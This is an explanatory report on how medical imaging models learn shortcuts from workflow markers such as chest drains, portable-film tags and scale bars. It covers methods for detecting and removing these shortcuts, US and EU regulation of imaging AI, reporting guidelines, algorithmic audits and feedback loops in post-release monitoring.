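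Other staff may not know what she knows. A radiologist with a hundred unread X-rays hasn't met the patients, and a doctor starting a night shift may not have heard which ones worried her colleague. A score that reflects that suspicion could help both of them decide which patients to put first. But they don't need an image model for that. At Mount Sinai, the hospital's records predicted fractures better than the images did. A radiologist can also sort a queue by the urgency of the order and see why a patient is at the top.

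Passing on a suspicion could also help if it prompted someone to act sooner. But using Epic's first sepsis model did not shorten the time to antibiotics in a study by Burgin and colleagues, cited by Kamran and colleagues. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version improves treatment or survival.

Patients whom nobody suspects still gain least, since a model can help them only by detecting the disease itself.

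If a hospital wants to combine suspicion with the image, Badgeley and colleagues suggest a joint model that reports how much of its estimate comes from each. Their example is a woman past menopause, whose risk of fracture is higher. If the model shows how much menopause raised its estimate, a doctor who knows that the patient takes hormone replacement therapy can adjust it. A doctor who has already taken a fall into account could adjust the estimate in the same way.

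## Ways to detect and remove reliance on workflow markers

Badgeley and colleagues could match injured and uninjured patients on 19 variables because Mount Sinai had recorded them. Most public archives record far fewer, and researchers can't match patients on variables that the hospital didn't record. Testing a model at another hospital doesn't require such records, but it doesn't reveal reliance on workflow habits that the hospitals share.

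Other methods for finding and removing shortcuts differ in practice mainly in how much the developer must already know. A few work even when the developer has no particular marker in mind, some need a guess about which marker matters, and most methods for removing a shortcut need a label for that marker on every training image.

### Predicting something the image can't show

Epidemiologists use negative controls to detect confounding without first having to guess its source. If vaccinated people in a study also have fewer broken legs, for example, they must differ from unvaccinated people in some way besides the vaccine.

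Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, applied this idea to more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research cohort. They trained ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network, to predict whether each person avoided refried beans and whether they avoided beer. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. (ZME Science gives the same figures as accuracies, which are a different measure.)

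A knee X-ray reveals a lot about the patient and the clinic, even though the joint itself doesn't show whether the patient likes beans. Networks trained on the same collection identified sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%, according to ZME Science. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) explain in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that the same group had already found that patients and their outcomes varied significantly between clinical centres.

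Any of these facts could predict diet indirectly. Suppose 70% of the people who avoid beer are women and 55% of those who drink it are men. By the formula used earlier for two hospitals, a program that recognised only sex would have an AUC of (0.70 + 0.55) / 2, or about 0.63. The patterns that Health Imaging calls bogus may well have been real differences between groups of people, though they had nothing to do with how beer affects a knee.

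The researchers tried to remove the likely causes, such as the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the site. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes these attempts as "only marginally successful". The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken. Hill says that when you stop a network from learning one element, "it will instead learn another it previously ignored".

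The experiment shows that an AUC of about 0.7 on this collection is weak evidence that a knee contains signs of anything, but it doesn't show that models trained to detect arthritis use the same cues. The researchers acknowledge this, writing that their examples of what a network can learn "merely" establish potential.

The experiment also provides little evidence about confounding by clinicians' suspicion. Its volunteers had X-rays at scheduled visits, so doctors' concerns had little influence on who was imaged or how. A negative control is only useful if it shares the confounding the developer is worried about. For a hospital's chest X-rays, a better control might be urinary infection, which can make patients ill enough to need bedside imaging but usually leaves no trace in the lungs. If a model could predict these infections from the X-ray, it would probably be detecting age, general illness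 or the routine of care.

### Changing one feature at a time

A developer who suspects that a model relies on a particular marker can edit that marker in the image and check whether the model's output changes, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars and DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers. Image generators allow the same test for features that a person could not paste in by hand.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that adds a disease to an existing chest X-ray. It combines RoentGen, which generates chest X-rays from written descriptions, with a method for altering an existing image. The user supplies a real X-ray and a phrase such as "right upper lobe mass", and the tool returns the same chest with a mass in it.

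A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 800 edited images and considered 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, the requested disease appeared in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, which appeared less reliably. The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, so the 93% figure may be too high.

Cooke and colleagues then took X-rays with no reported abnormality, added one disease at a time and ran the altered images through four existing models. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. One large pretrained model, ElixrB, raised its pneumonia and lung-fluid scores by 58 to 75 percentile points when the researchers added a different disease. Another, Ark+, was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for every other condition by 20 to 58 points. The researchers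 think the models tend to treat any sign of illness as evidence of every illness.

Some of those increases may have been correct, because many of the images did show an enlarged heart. This unrequested change appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases and in 92% of those with added lung fluid. RoentGen learned from a hospital archive, so it can reproduce the archive's correlations along with the disease. A similar tool asked to add a collapsed lung might also add a drain, which would invalidate the test.

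The edited images were also useful for training. A model trained on NIH X-rays and edited copies of them had AUCs 3% to 19% higher in internal tests than one trained on the real images alone. In external tests, its AUCs were 1% to 11% higher for five of six diseases. However, each edited image contained only one added disease, and the model learned that pattern too, so it tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

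RoentMod edits diseases but not workflow markers, so these results provide little evidence about reliance on portable tags or drains. The method would be more relevant here if it could remove a drain from an X-ray while leaving the collapsed lung unchanged, or the reverse.

### Heat maps, one at a time and in bulk

Heat maps are popular partly because developers don't have to specify a suspected cue in advance. But someone has to look at the map and recognise what it highlights. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* points out that most such inspections go image by image and assume that people can see the cue. Maps can also change when developers retrain the same network from a different random start. And a map shows only a location. If it highlights the heart on a bedside film, the network may be responding to heart disease, to the magnification caused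 by the beam, or to both.

The paper proposes OSCAR, a method that compares heat maps across a whole test set. It needs three models. The first is the one under examination. The second predicts the same disease but is trained on data balanced so that the suspected attribute doesn't help. The third predicts the attribute itself.

OSCAR divides every heat map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank across all test images to get one ranking per model. It then removes whatever the balanced model's ranking explains from the other two models' rankings and measures the correlation between what remains. A high correlation means that the examined model differs from the balanced one by relying on the regions that reveal the attribute.

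The researchers tested this on Stanford chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the disease and sex as the attribute. They made the two coincide in all but 50 of 10,000 training images. The correlation was about 0.9 for one network design and 0.8 for another, and it fell as they added images that broke the pattern.

A simple classifier recovered the patient's sex from the first design's internal activity with an AUC of 0.92 for the biased model and 0.91 for the balanced one. The balanced model still did much better on its worst group, so testing only for the presence of information about sex would have missed this difference.

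It is easy to confuse containing a cue with using it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 toolkit for finding shortcuts in models' internal representations, lists among its examples a scanner that predicts hip fracture labels with perfect accuracy. But in Badgeley and colleagues' hip study, the image predicted the scanner perfectly, and the scanner predicted fractures much less accurately.

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues test more directly whether a model uses the information it encodes. They trained 125 versions of a model that detects enlarged hearts, encouraging some to encode the patient's race and discouraging others. Versions that encoded race more strongly tended to treat Black and white patients less equally (a correlation of 0.469), which suggests the model was using race. The same approach could work for a portable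 tag, though it requires training many models.

OSCAR is less useful for repair. Using its maps to reduce the influence of regions associated with sex raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one chest X-ray network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in the other. The same method raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8% on photographs of faces, where the cue (gender) was concentrated in a small area. Sex affects much of a chest X-ray, and so does the scanner used to take it.

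OSCAR also needs a label for the suspected attribute and enough counterexamples to train a balanced model. A developer who has both could often use the balanced model instead. The researchers argue that the test is still worthwhile because balancing usually means discarding images, and OSCAR can show whether that is necessary.

### Covering or cropping out the marker

The simplest repair is to hide the marker before training. To do this, a developer has to know where the marker is, but not which patients it goes with.

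Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a test by Paul Yi and collaborators on 40,561 X-rays of the arm and hand. They trained three networks to tell normal from abnormal images. The network trained on the original images had an AUC of 0.844, the one trained on images with the printed or radiopaque labels hidden under a black box had an AUC of 0.857, and the one trained on the labels alone had an AUC of 0.638.

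The labels therefore carried some information about the diagnosis, but the network did slightly better without them. A radiologist inspected 500 heat maps and found that the first network emphasised the labels in 89% of them. However, the labels alone supported an AUC of only 0.638, so much of the first network's 0.844 must have come from the anatomy. Someone who saw only the heat maps might wrongly conclude that the network was mostly reading the labels.

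The comparison doesn't measure how much the first network used the labels, because the researchers trained a new network on images with the labels covered. To measure that, they would have had to run the first network on images with the labels covered.

Covering a label can also leave a clue, because the black box still shows where the label was and how big it was. ZME Science gives the blacked-out areas that hospitals use to hide patients' details as an example of what could identify a clinical site. Cropping avoids this and seems to have helped the Adelaide hip model. Neither method works for a marker that affects the whole image, such as the bedside projection. Covering or cropping out a chest drain would often remove part of the lung that the model needs.

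### Balancing the training data

If a developer knows which training images contain the marker, she can break its link with the disease by making some images count more than others. Among the 1,000 hypothetical patients, 12% had the disease overall, but the rate was 29% for portable images and 6% for standard ones. Give each patient this weight:

weight = share of all patients with that diagnosis / share with that diagnosis among patients with the same tag

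A diseased patient with a standard image then counts about twice (12% / 5.9%), and one with a portable image counts 0.41 times (12% / 29.2%). Healthy patients count 0.94 times with a standard image and 1.24 times with a portable one. After weighting, 12% of the patients with each image type have the disease, so the tag no longer predicts it and a model gains nothing from learning the tag by itself. Showing the model the rarer combinations of tag and disease more often has much the same effect.

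Müller and Berens tested balancing in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs in Stanford X-rays, with the patient's sex as the confounder. They chose training images so that 95% followed one pattern of sex and disease, then tested the models on images where 95% followed the reverse pattern. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.46 on the test images, slightly worse than guessing, while balancing raised it to 0.84.

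The method requires a marker label on every image and at least some patients who break the pattern, who made up 5% of the training set here. If every diseased patient has a drain and no healthy patient does, there are no such patients to give extra weight to. A very small group is also risky, because the model trains on the same few images repeatedly and may memorise them.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

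*Feature disentanglement* is meant to separate two kinds of information inside the network. In Müller and Berens's version, the network reduces each X-ray to four numbers, then predicts the disease from the first two and the patient's sex from the other two. A training penalty discourages statistical dependence between the pairs, so that the pair used for the disease should contain nothing about sex.

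Müller and Berens compared several ways of calculating the penalty. Distance correlation is a measure that equals zero only when two sets of numbers are independent. Mutual information has the same property, but estimating it requires training another network alongside the first. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier tries to recover the patient's sex and the main network learns to prevent it. These are some of their results for the chest X-rays:

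| Method | AUC, original test set | AUC, pattern reversed | Accuracy in recovering sex from the disease pair | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Balancing alone | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
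| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Guessing would identify the patient's sex correctly 50% of the time, so the last two methods removed nearly all of that information from the disease pair. Balancing alone gave almost the same AUC but left much more of that information. If diagnostic accuracy is the only goal, separation added little on these X-rays.

It helped more on retinal scans to which the researchers had added an artificial noise pattern. With the pattern reversed, the AUC was 0.74 with ordinary training, 0.90 with balancing, and 0.98 with both balancing and distance correlation.

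Both confounders are easier to target than a doctor's suspicion, because hospitals record sex and the researchers created the other confounder themselves. The improvements were also generally smaller when the link in the training data was weaker than 95%.

Another approach trains a model to imitate one that never had access to the shortcut. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh use such a model as a "teacher" to guide the intermediate layers of a "student" that learns from biased data. On images where the shortcut was present but no longer predicted the disease, the student matched or outperformed a network trained on clean data.

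The clean network also did significantly worse when the researchers added noise to the test images. A marker can therefore affect a network even if it was absent from the training data, which may also be relevant to the skin cancer programs that reacted to ink and scale bars. The shortcuts in this experiment were artificial. To apply the method to drains, a developer would first need a teacher that doesn't rely on drains.

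### Correcting the scores after training

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen adjust a trained network's output without changing the network itself. They argue that a model trained in the ordinary way learns how common the disease is among patients with and without the marker, and that this prevalence affects its scores. That effect is the workflow term in the log-odds formula given earlier, and subtracting it should leave the evidence from the findings.

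Kina and Petersen arranged their training data so that 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75% of those without a collapsed lung had no drain. The odds of disease were therefore 3 to 1 with a drain and 1 to 3 without. Dividing the predicted odds by three for patients with a drain, and multiplying them by three for patients without one, corrects for this difference. A score of 60% for a patient with a drain becomes 33%, and a score of 40% for a patient without one becomes 67%. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images.

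One test of the method used patients who break the usual pattern, comparing undrained patients who had a collapsed lung with drained patients who didn't. The original network had an AUC of 0.23, so it usually ranked the patient without a collapsed lung higher. Correction raised the AUC to 0.73 in this group, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 among patients who fit the pattern.

The correction doesn't make the network better at comparing two patients who both have drains, because it moves their scores along the same curve. It also requires a person or program to determine whether each new patient has a drain, which would be easy for a doctor at the bedside but harder for software sorting a queue. The test sets were small, with 100 images in total for the Stanford data.

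### Using a language model to find the suspects

Most of these repairs begin with a person naming the marker. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried using a language model for that step in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They work mainly at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. One of their experiments uses chest drains.

Researchers selected 1,152 X-rays from the Stanford archive, one per patient. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and half showed neither. The drain therefore predicted the label perfectly, and a model could fit the training labels by learning to detect either the drain or the collapsed lung. Balancing these images was impossible because none showed one without the other.

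The test set contained 100 other patients, 25 for each combination of disease and drain. The researchers used RAD-DINO, an existing network that turns an X-ray into 768 numbers, without changing it. They trained only a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of those numbers. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training the same classifier on data balanced for drains raised it to 56.0%.

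To look for the shortcut, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-expresses RAD-DINO's output as 12,288 features, only a few of which are active at any point in the image. They kept the 120 features that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from the others.

Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, then described what each feature highlighted and scored it from 0 to 10. With one set of instructions, it scored how clearly the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. With the other, it scored how far the feature marked something other than evidence of a collapsed lung, and 38 features scored at least 8. The model had no drain labels in either case, and the second set of instructions did not single out drains as the target, but it still identified drain features. It also flagged heart-monitor leads,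 image borders, and side markers with printed "portable" or "upright" text.

The researchers next converted the flagged features into a form that a penalty could act on. They ranked another 600 X-rays by how strongly the flagged features appeared, then compared the top and bottom 40% among patients with the same diagnosis. The average difference between the two groups is a direction in the space of 768 numbers. Moving an X-ray's numbers along this direction makes them more like those of an X-ray with a drain. The researchers also used up to seven more directions to capture drains in different positions and other suspect cues.

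Finally, they trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions. For a single direction *v* and a classifier with weights *w*, the simplest version is:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ (w · v)²

The term *w* · *v* measures how much the score changes when the image's numbers move along *v*. If it is zero, making the X-ray look more or less like one with a drain doesn't change the score. The constant λ sets how strongly the classifier is penalized for relying on the drain. RAD-DINO still encodes the drain, but the classifier learns to ignore it.

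When the researchers calculated the direction from drain labels, the penalty closed most of the gap between ordinary and balanced training. With the language model's features and several directions, it matched or outperformed balanced training in several cases. Fel and colleagues suggest that one direction may not capture all drains, which vary in side and course, or that the language model's features may include other misleading cues that balancing for drains leaves in place.

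These results are encouraging for finding suspected markers, but the accuracy is poor. For the worst-served patients it is 56%, hardly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. The test is also too small to rank the methods. Each group has 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. If a classifier is right for 14 of 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 73%. A method that beat balanced training by a few points might have done so by chance, especially as the researchers compared many versions.

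The experiment also relied on drain labels more than the language model's instructions suggest. The 600 extra X-rays had equal numbers of patients with and without drains in each diagnosis group, and the researchers chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set divided by drain status. A developer who had never thought of drains could not do either. The experiment shows that a language model can recognise a shortcut without labels for it, but it does not show that the whole repair works without them.

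Keeping RAD-DINO fixed made the problem easier too. In another experiment, the researchers trained a whole network to distinguish land birds from water birds in images where the background always matched the bird. When they penalized one fixed direction, the network moved the background information to a different direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they had to recalculate the direction repeatedly during training. Worst-group accuracy then reached 93% to 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

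Methods that tried to delete the background entirely could appear to work when they hadn't. After researchers applied one of these methods, a simple detector could barely find the background in the layer they had edited, but a more flexible detector found it almost perfectly. Two layers later, the simple detector could find it again. Developers who check a repair with the same kind of detector they used to make it may therefore miss background information that remains.

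### Confounders that nobody measured

Repairs to imaging models, like epidemiologists' adjustments, can't correct for a suspicion that nobody recorded. Balancing, disentanglement and recalibration need labelled markers, and masking works only if someone has noticed the marker. Müller and Berens caution that controlling one confounder doesn't rule out others, and that a model may switch to a different cue once the first stops working. Hill and his colleagues describe the same thing with the knee X-rays.

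A language model widens the search, but it can recognise only features that it can describe, such as heart-monitor leads. A faint difference in how two scanners process an image may have no recognisable description, even though a network can use it.

Wrong labels cause problems even when the marker is known, and some of the drain labels that Pedersen and colleagues checked were wrong. Labels now take little time or computing power to produce. The coding agent in Zhao and colleagues' experiment trained its drain detector in 30 minutes on a single graphics card. To avoid missing drains, it flagged every image with an estimated drain probability of at least 5%, but a cut-off that low tends to produce false alarms.

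Among the 1,000 hypothetical patients, the odds of disease are 6.5 times as high for portable images as for standard ones. Perfect balancing would reduce that ratio to 1. But suppose the developer balances the data using software that gets the tag wrong in 10% of images, at random. The disease rate would then be 12% in both groups according to the software's labels. By the true tags, it would be 19% for patients with portable images and 10% for the others, so the odds would still be 2.2 times as high. Epidemiologists call this residual confounding. The developer's own checks wouldn't reveal it, because they would use the same faulty labels.

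Removing a marker can also remove evidence of disease. A ruler beside a mole partly reflects the mole's size, so a network forced to discard everything correlated with the ruler may lose some ability to judge size. Kina and Petersen make the same objection to methods that force a network's internal representation to ignore the marker, and they think it helps explain why those methods have had limited success.

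The loss of accuracy from a repair varies with the disease. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues found versions of their enlarged-heart model that treated patients more equally with no apparent loss of accuracy. They found a trade-off between equal treatment and accuracy for fluid around the lungs, in a dataset they had deliberately biased. A developer can't tell in advance whether there will be a trade-off, and accuracy at the training hospital is a poor guide because, as Jones and Glocker proved, a successful repair can lower it there.

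## What approval and monitoring of medical AI can ask for

A hospital that buys an imaging program can rarely match patients or edit markers itself, so it depends on what regulators required the manufacturer to test and on what the manufacturer published.

### American rules already mention confounders

*Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, an entry in the online Code of Federal Regulations, covers software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous. The manufacturer must show that the software improves doctors' performance. The test set must also include enough cases from "subsets defined by clinically relevant confounders" to estimate performance in each subset with a confidence interval, and the labeling must summarise results by confounder.

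That is close to what the drain studies show is needed, but the rule's examples of confounders are lesion and organ characteristics, disease stages and imaging equipment, and only imaging equipment is a workflow marker. A company could report results by scanner and tumour size without separating photographs with surgical ink from those without it, unless a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected.

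The same examples appear in FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*, the rule for programs that move urgent images up a radiologist's queue. A newer rule, the eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, from June 2026, covers programs that measure structures in images. Manufacturers must describe their training data, including how people annotated it and which confounder subsets it contains. They must also use test data independent of the training data. The rule doesn't require test data from another hospital, so new patients from the same wards might qualify.

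A change control plan lets a manufacturer make agreed updates without a new application each time. This rule requires the labeling to give a version history and current performance, which helps because an update can introduce a shortcut that the first version lacked.

The FDA's broader advice is still a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued in January 2025. In it, the FDA proposed that labeling give the sources and study sites of both the development and validation data, so that a buyer could see whether the two sets of hospitals overlap. The FDA also recommends explaining how experts set the reference standard and reporting performance by disease severity, geographic site and equipment. It acknowledges that models may rely on "data correlations that may not map directly to biologically plausible mechanisms", a description that fits a portable tag. Taylor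 (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising the draft is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final version will not bind manufacturers.

The FDA recently denied a petition from Harrison.ai, the company behind Annalise CXR, for a partial exemption for radiology programs that detect, diagnose or triage. The exemption would have let manufacturers with an earlier clearance for a similar program skip the 510(k) process, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the agency's concerns as variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* quotes the agency's view that a clearance "may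 not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes used to develop the cleared device. The chest drain results support the agency, since two programs for the same disease can differ greatly in how well they detect it in untreated patients.

Oversight of report generators is less developed. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI, and it plans to draft guidance on these devices.

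### European rules that start in 2028

Two sets of European rules apply to imaging software. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to collect clinical evidence for the intended use and to keep monitoring the device after release. Most diagnostic software also needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. The regulation has no provisions specific to machine learning, so workflow markers will be tested for only if the manufacturer or the assessor thinks to do it.

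The AI Act of 2024 is more specific. Its Article 10 covers the origin and labelling of training data, possible biases, and whether the data suit the setting where the system will operate. Article 13 requires instructions that, where appropriate, describe performance for particular groups of people. Neither article mentions markers of clinical routine, although an assessor could reasonably treat a drain that predicts the label as a bias in the data.

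The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that these duties apply to AI-enabled medical devices, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design stays the same. A chest X-ray program trained on poorly documented archives could therefore stay on the market indefinitely without meeting Article 10.

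The duties may shrink before then. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers need not comply twice. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal to remove medical devices from the high-risk rules. The 2026 amendments kept devices under those rules, but Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is due to vote in December on simplifying the device regulations themselves.

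### Reporting guidelines

Researchers have their own checklists for publishing studies of models. One is TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024 for prediction models. Authors who follow it report where the data came from, how the development and evaluation data differ, and how the model performs in key subgroups. They also give details of any treatments patients had received, which would include chest drains, and explain how they handled those treatments in the study.

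STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy. It adds items on datasets, bias and fairness to the STARD 2015 checklist, under which authors state whether the people who set the reference standard had access to clinical information. When labels come from radiology reports, the radiologists usually had that access.

Both checklists concern what authors disclose. An author can comply with TRIPOD+AI by reporting clearly that nobody tested the model at a second hospital.

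| | Status in December 2026 | Test at another hospital | Results by subgroup | Origin of data and labels | Workflow markers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US imaging rules | Binding | No explicit requirement | Yes, by confounder | Most detailed in the 2026 rule | Imaging equipment |
| FDA draft guidance | Draft, not binding | Labeling lists study sites | Yes | Yes | Equipment and site |
| EU device regulation | Binding | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement | General clinical evidence | None |
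| EU AI Act | Applies to devices from August 2028 | No explicit requirement | Where appropriate | Yes | None |
| TRIPOD+AI | Guideline for authors | Disclosure only | Disclosure | Disclosure | Treatments received |
| STARD-AI | Guideline for authors | Disclosure only | Disclosure | Disclosure | Clinical information behind the reference standard |

### What manufacturers publish

In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues read the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices cleared between January 2015 and December 2020. The summaries for 126 devices described only retrospective studies, which use data that hospitals had already collected. The summaries for 93 devices reported no evaluation at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

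In a later survey, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) found little more information in the summaries of 692 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests, and 81.6% did not give their ages.

Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 radiology AI products approved for sale in Europe and found some for 36. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search with 173 products and found some for 66%. That is an improvement, but a published paper may test a model only on patients who resemble those it was trained on.

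The American surveys measured only public disclosure, and a manufacturer may have given the FDA subgroup results that never reached the public summary. But a hospital deciding whether to buy a program has only that summary. The surveys also counted sites and demographics but not workflow markers such as drains, portable films or ink, so they don't show how many companies have checked for those markers. There is reason for concern about recent products too. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, the Radiological Society of North America said that prospective trials remain relatively scarce and that developers train most imaging models on retrospective data alone.

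### The medical algorithmic audit

Liu, Glocker, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to look for failures that don't show up in average scores. *The medical algorithmic audit* adapts a procedure that technology companies developed to audit their own systems, and combines it with failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing what could go wrong and ranking the dangers.

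The auditors first define the program's intended use and the harms they are worried about. They then map how it fits into patients' care, collect documents about its data and earlier tests, and test it. Afterwards they decide what to change, whether to restrict its use, and when to audit it again.

Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, someone with clinical knowledge looks through the mistakes for a pattern, as a radiologist did when he or she noticed the missing drains in CheXNet's errors. Subgroup testing measures performance in groups the auditors chose in advance. Adversarial testing changes the inputs to provoke a failure, as when researchers added scale bars to photographs of moles.

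For a pneumothorax program, the map of care would show that an emergency patient usually has no drain when the first X-ray reaches the queue. Missing a pneumothorax in that patient would be a severe failure, and a good overall AUC would make it hard to detect, so the audit would rank it near the top of the list before any testing. This early ranking is the audit's main advantage over a standard list of subgroups by age, sex and scanner.

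Liu and colleagues think developers and the institutions that use their products share responsibility for auditing. Developers know the training data, and hospitals know their own routines. The audit of the Adelaide hip fracture model found problems in an otherwise excellent system. But the method depends on the auditors' skill, and nobody has shown that two teams auditing the same model would find the same faults.

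### Should regulators choose the subgroups?

A regulator could go further and name the subgroups itself. For pneumothorax software, it could require figures for sensitivity in patients without drains and for specificity in patients with drains but no pneumothorax. The American rules would need little rewriting, because their phrase "clinically relevant confounders" already covers drains.

A program's overall sensitivity doesn't show whether it works as well for untreated patients as for treated ones. *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American regulation, reports that BriefCase, a cleared program that flags suspected pneumothorax, had a sensitivity of 94.2% on 139 positive cases, which means that it missed eight. Suppose that 80% of the 139 patients had drains, as in the NIH test images. About 28 would then have had no drain. If all eight misses were among those 28, the sensitivity would be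 100% with drains and 71% without. The overall sensitivity would be the same if the misses were spread evenly and the program worked just as well for untreated patients.

In the same example, the statistical objection is that 28 undrained cases are too few. If a program detects 20 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 53% to 85%, which is too wide to tell a poor program from a decent one. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 140 undrained cases, as many as all the positive cases in that test. A company that collected positive cases at random would need about 700 to get 140 undrained ones.

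It can search emergency departments for undrained cases instead of collecting them at random, then report drained and undrained cases separately so that the unusual mix does not distort the result. For a rare disease with several rare markers, even a deliberate search may not find enough cases. Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a model performs equally well in 20 independent subgroups and a regulator tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significantly different is 64%. Regulators would have to choose a few subgroups in advance, for clinical reasons, and treat differences in the rest as leads to follow up.

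Missing records are a harder problem. A company can pay people to label drains, or use a detector and have radiologists check its results on the test set, but it can't recover a suspicion the doctor never wrote down. The urgency of the order and the doctor's written reason for it are partial substitutes, and many hospitals already store both. Regulators could ask manufacturers to keep these fields for new test data, which would allow the kind of matching that exposed confounding in the Mount Sinai hip model.

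The objection about cost is weakest for common, dangerous conditions. A few hundred extra labels cost little compared with a program that many hospitals will use for years. But small companies would feel the expense more, and requiring labels for every conceivable device and marking would cost a great deal for little benefit. Developers might also fix only the markers on the official list, and adding an open-ended audit would give them less reason to stop there.

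### When a model changes its own labels

A busy hospital produces thousands of new cases, so monitoring after release can cover many more cases than a small test set. It usually compares the model's output with the radiologists' reports, but those reports are not independent of the output if the radiologists saw it before writing.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The model flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Radiologists working alone would have reported every case correctly. With the model's output on the screen, they accept one in five of its mistakes. As a result, 18 healthy patients get a positive label and four diseased patients get a negative one.

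| | True value | Measured against the new reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 86% |
| Specificity | 90% | 92% |

The model appears to have improved, although its output is the same and the reports are worse. If the developer retrains on these reports, the next version will learn the 22 errors as correct answers. If most of the false alarms were on bedside films, the new labels would also strengthen the link between bedside films and disease.

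Experiments support the first step in this process. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers rated 82% and about 45% correctly. Even the experts' ratings moved towards the suggestions, though the setting was artificial and radiologists may trust a real program less after seeing it fail.

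Feedback can also make a good model look worse. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient who then recovers, the record shows a false alarm. Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this with records from 130,000 intensive care admissions. When they retrained a mortality prediction model on data that its own use had altered, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%. They had to assume how doctors would respond and how well treatment would work, so the result shows that the damage could be large but doesn't measure it in practice.

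No published study appears to measure how labels derived from radiology reports changed after a hospital began using an imaging model, and how much of the change came from the model. The closest real-world evidence is Wong and colleagues' mildly reassuring result for Epic's updated sepsis model, but using a model may affect a radiologist's wording differently from a sepsis definition based on orders and measurements.

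Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. Most cleared imaging programs don't learn continuously, but a company that periodically retrains on new reports can create the same feedback loop more slowly. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by September 2027, which would be a good place to address this risk.

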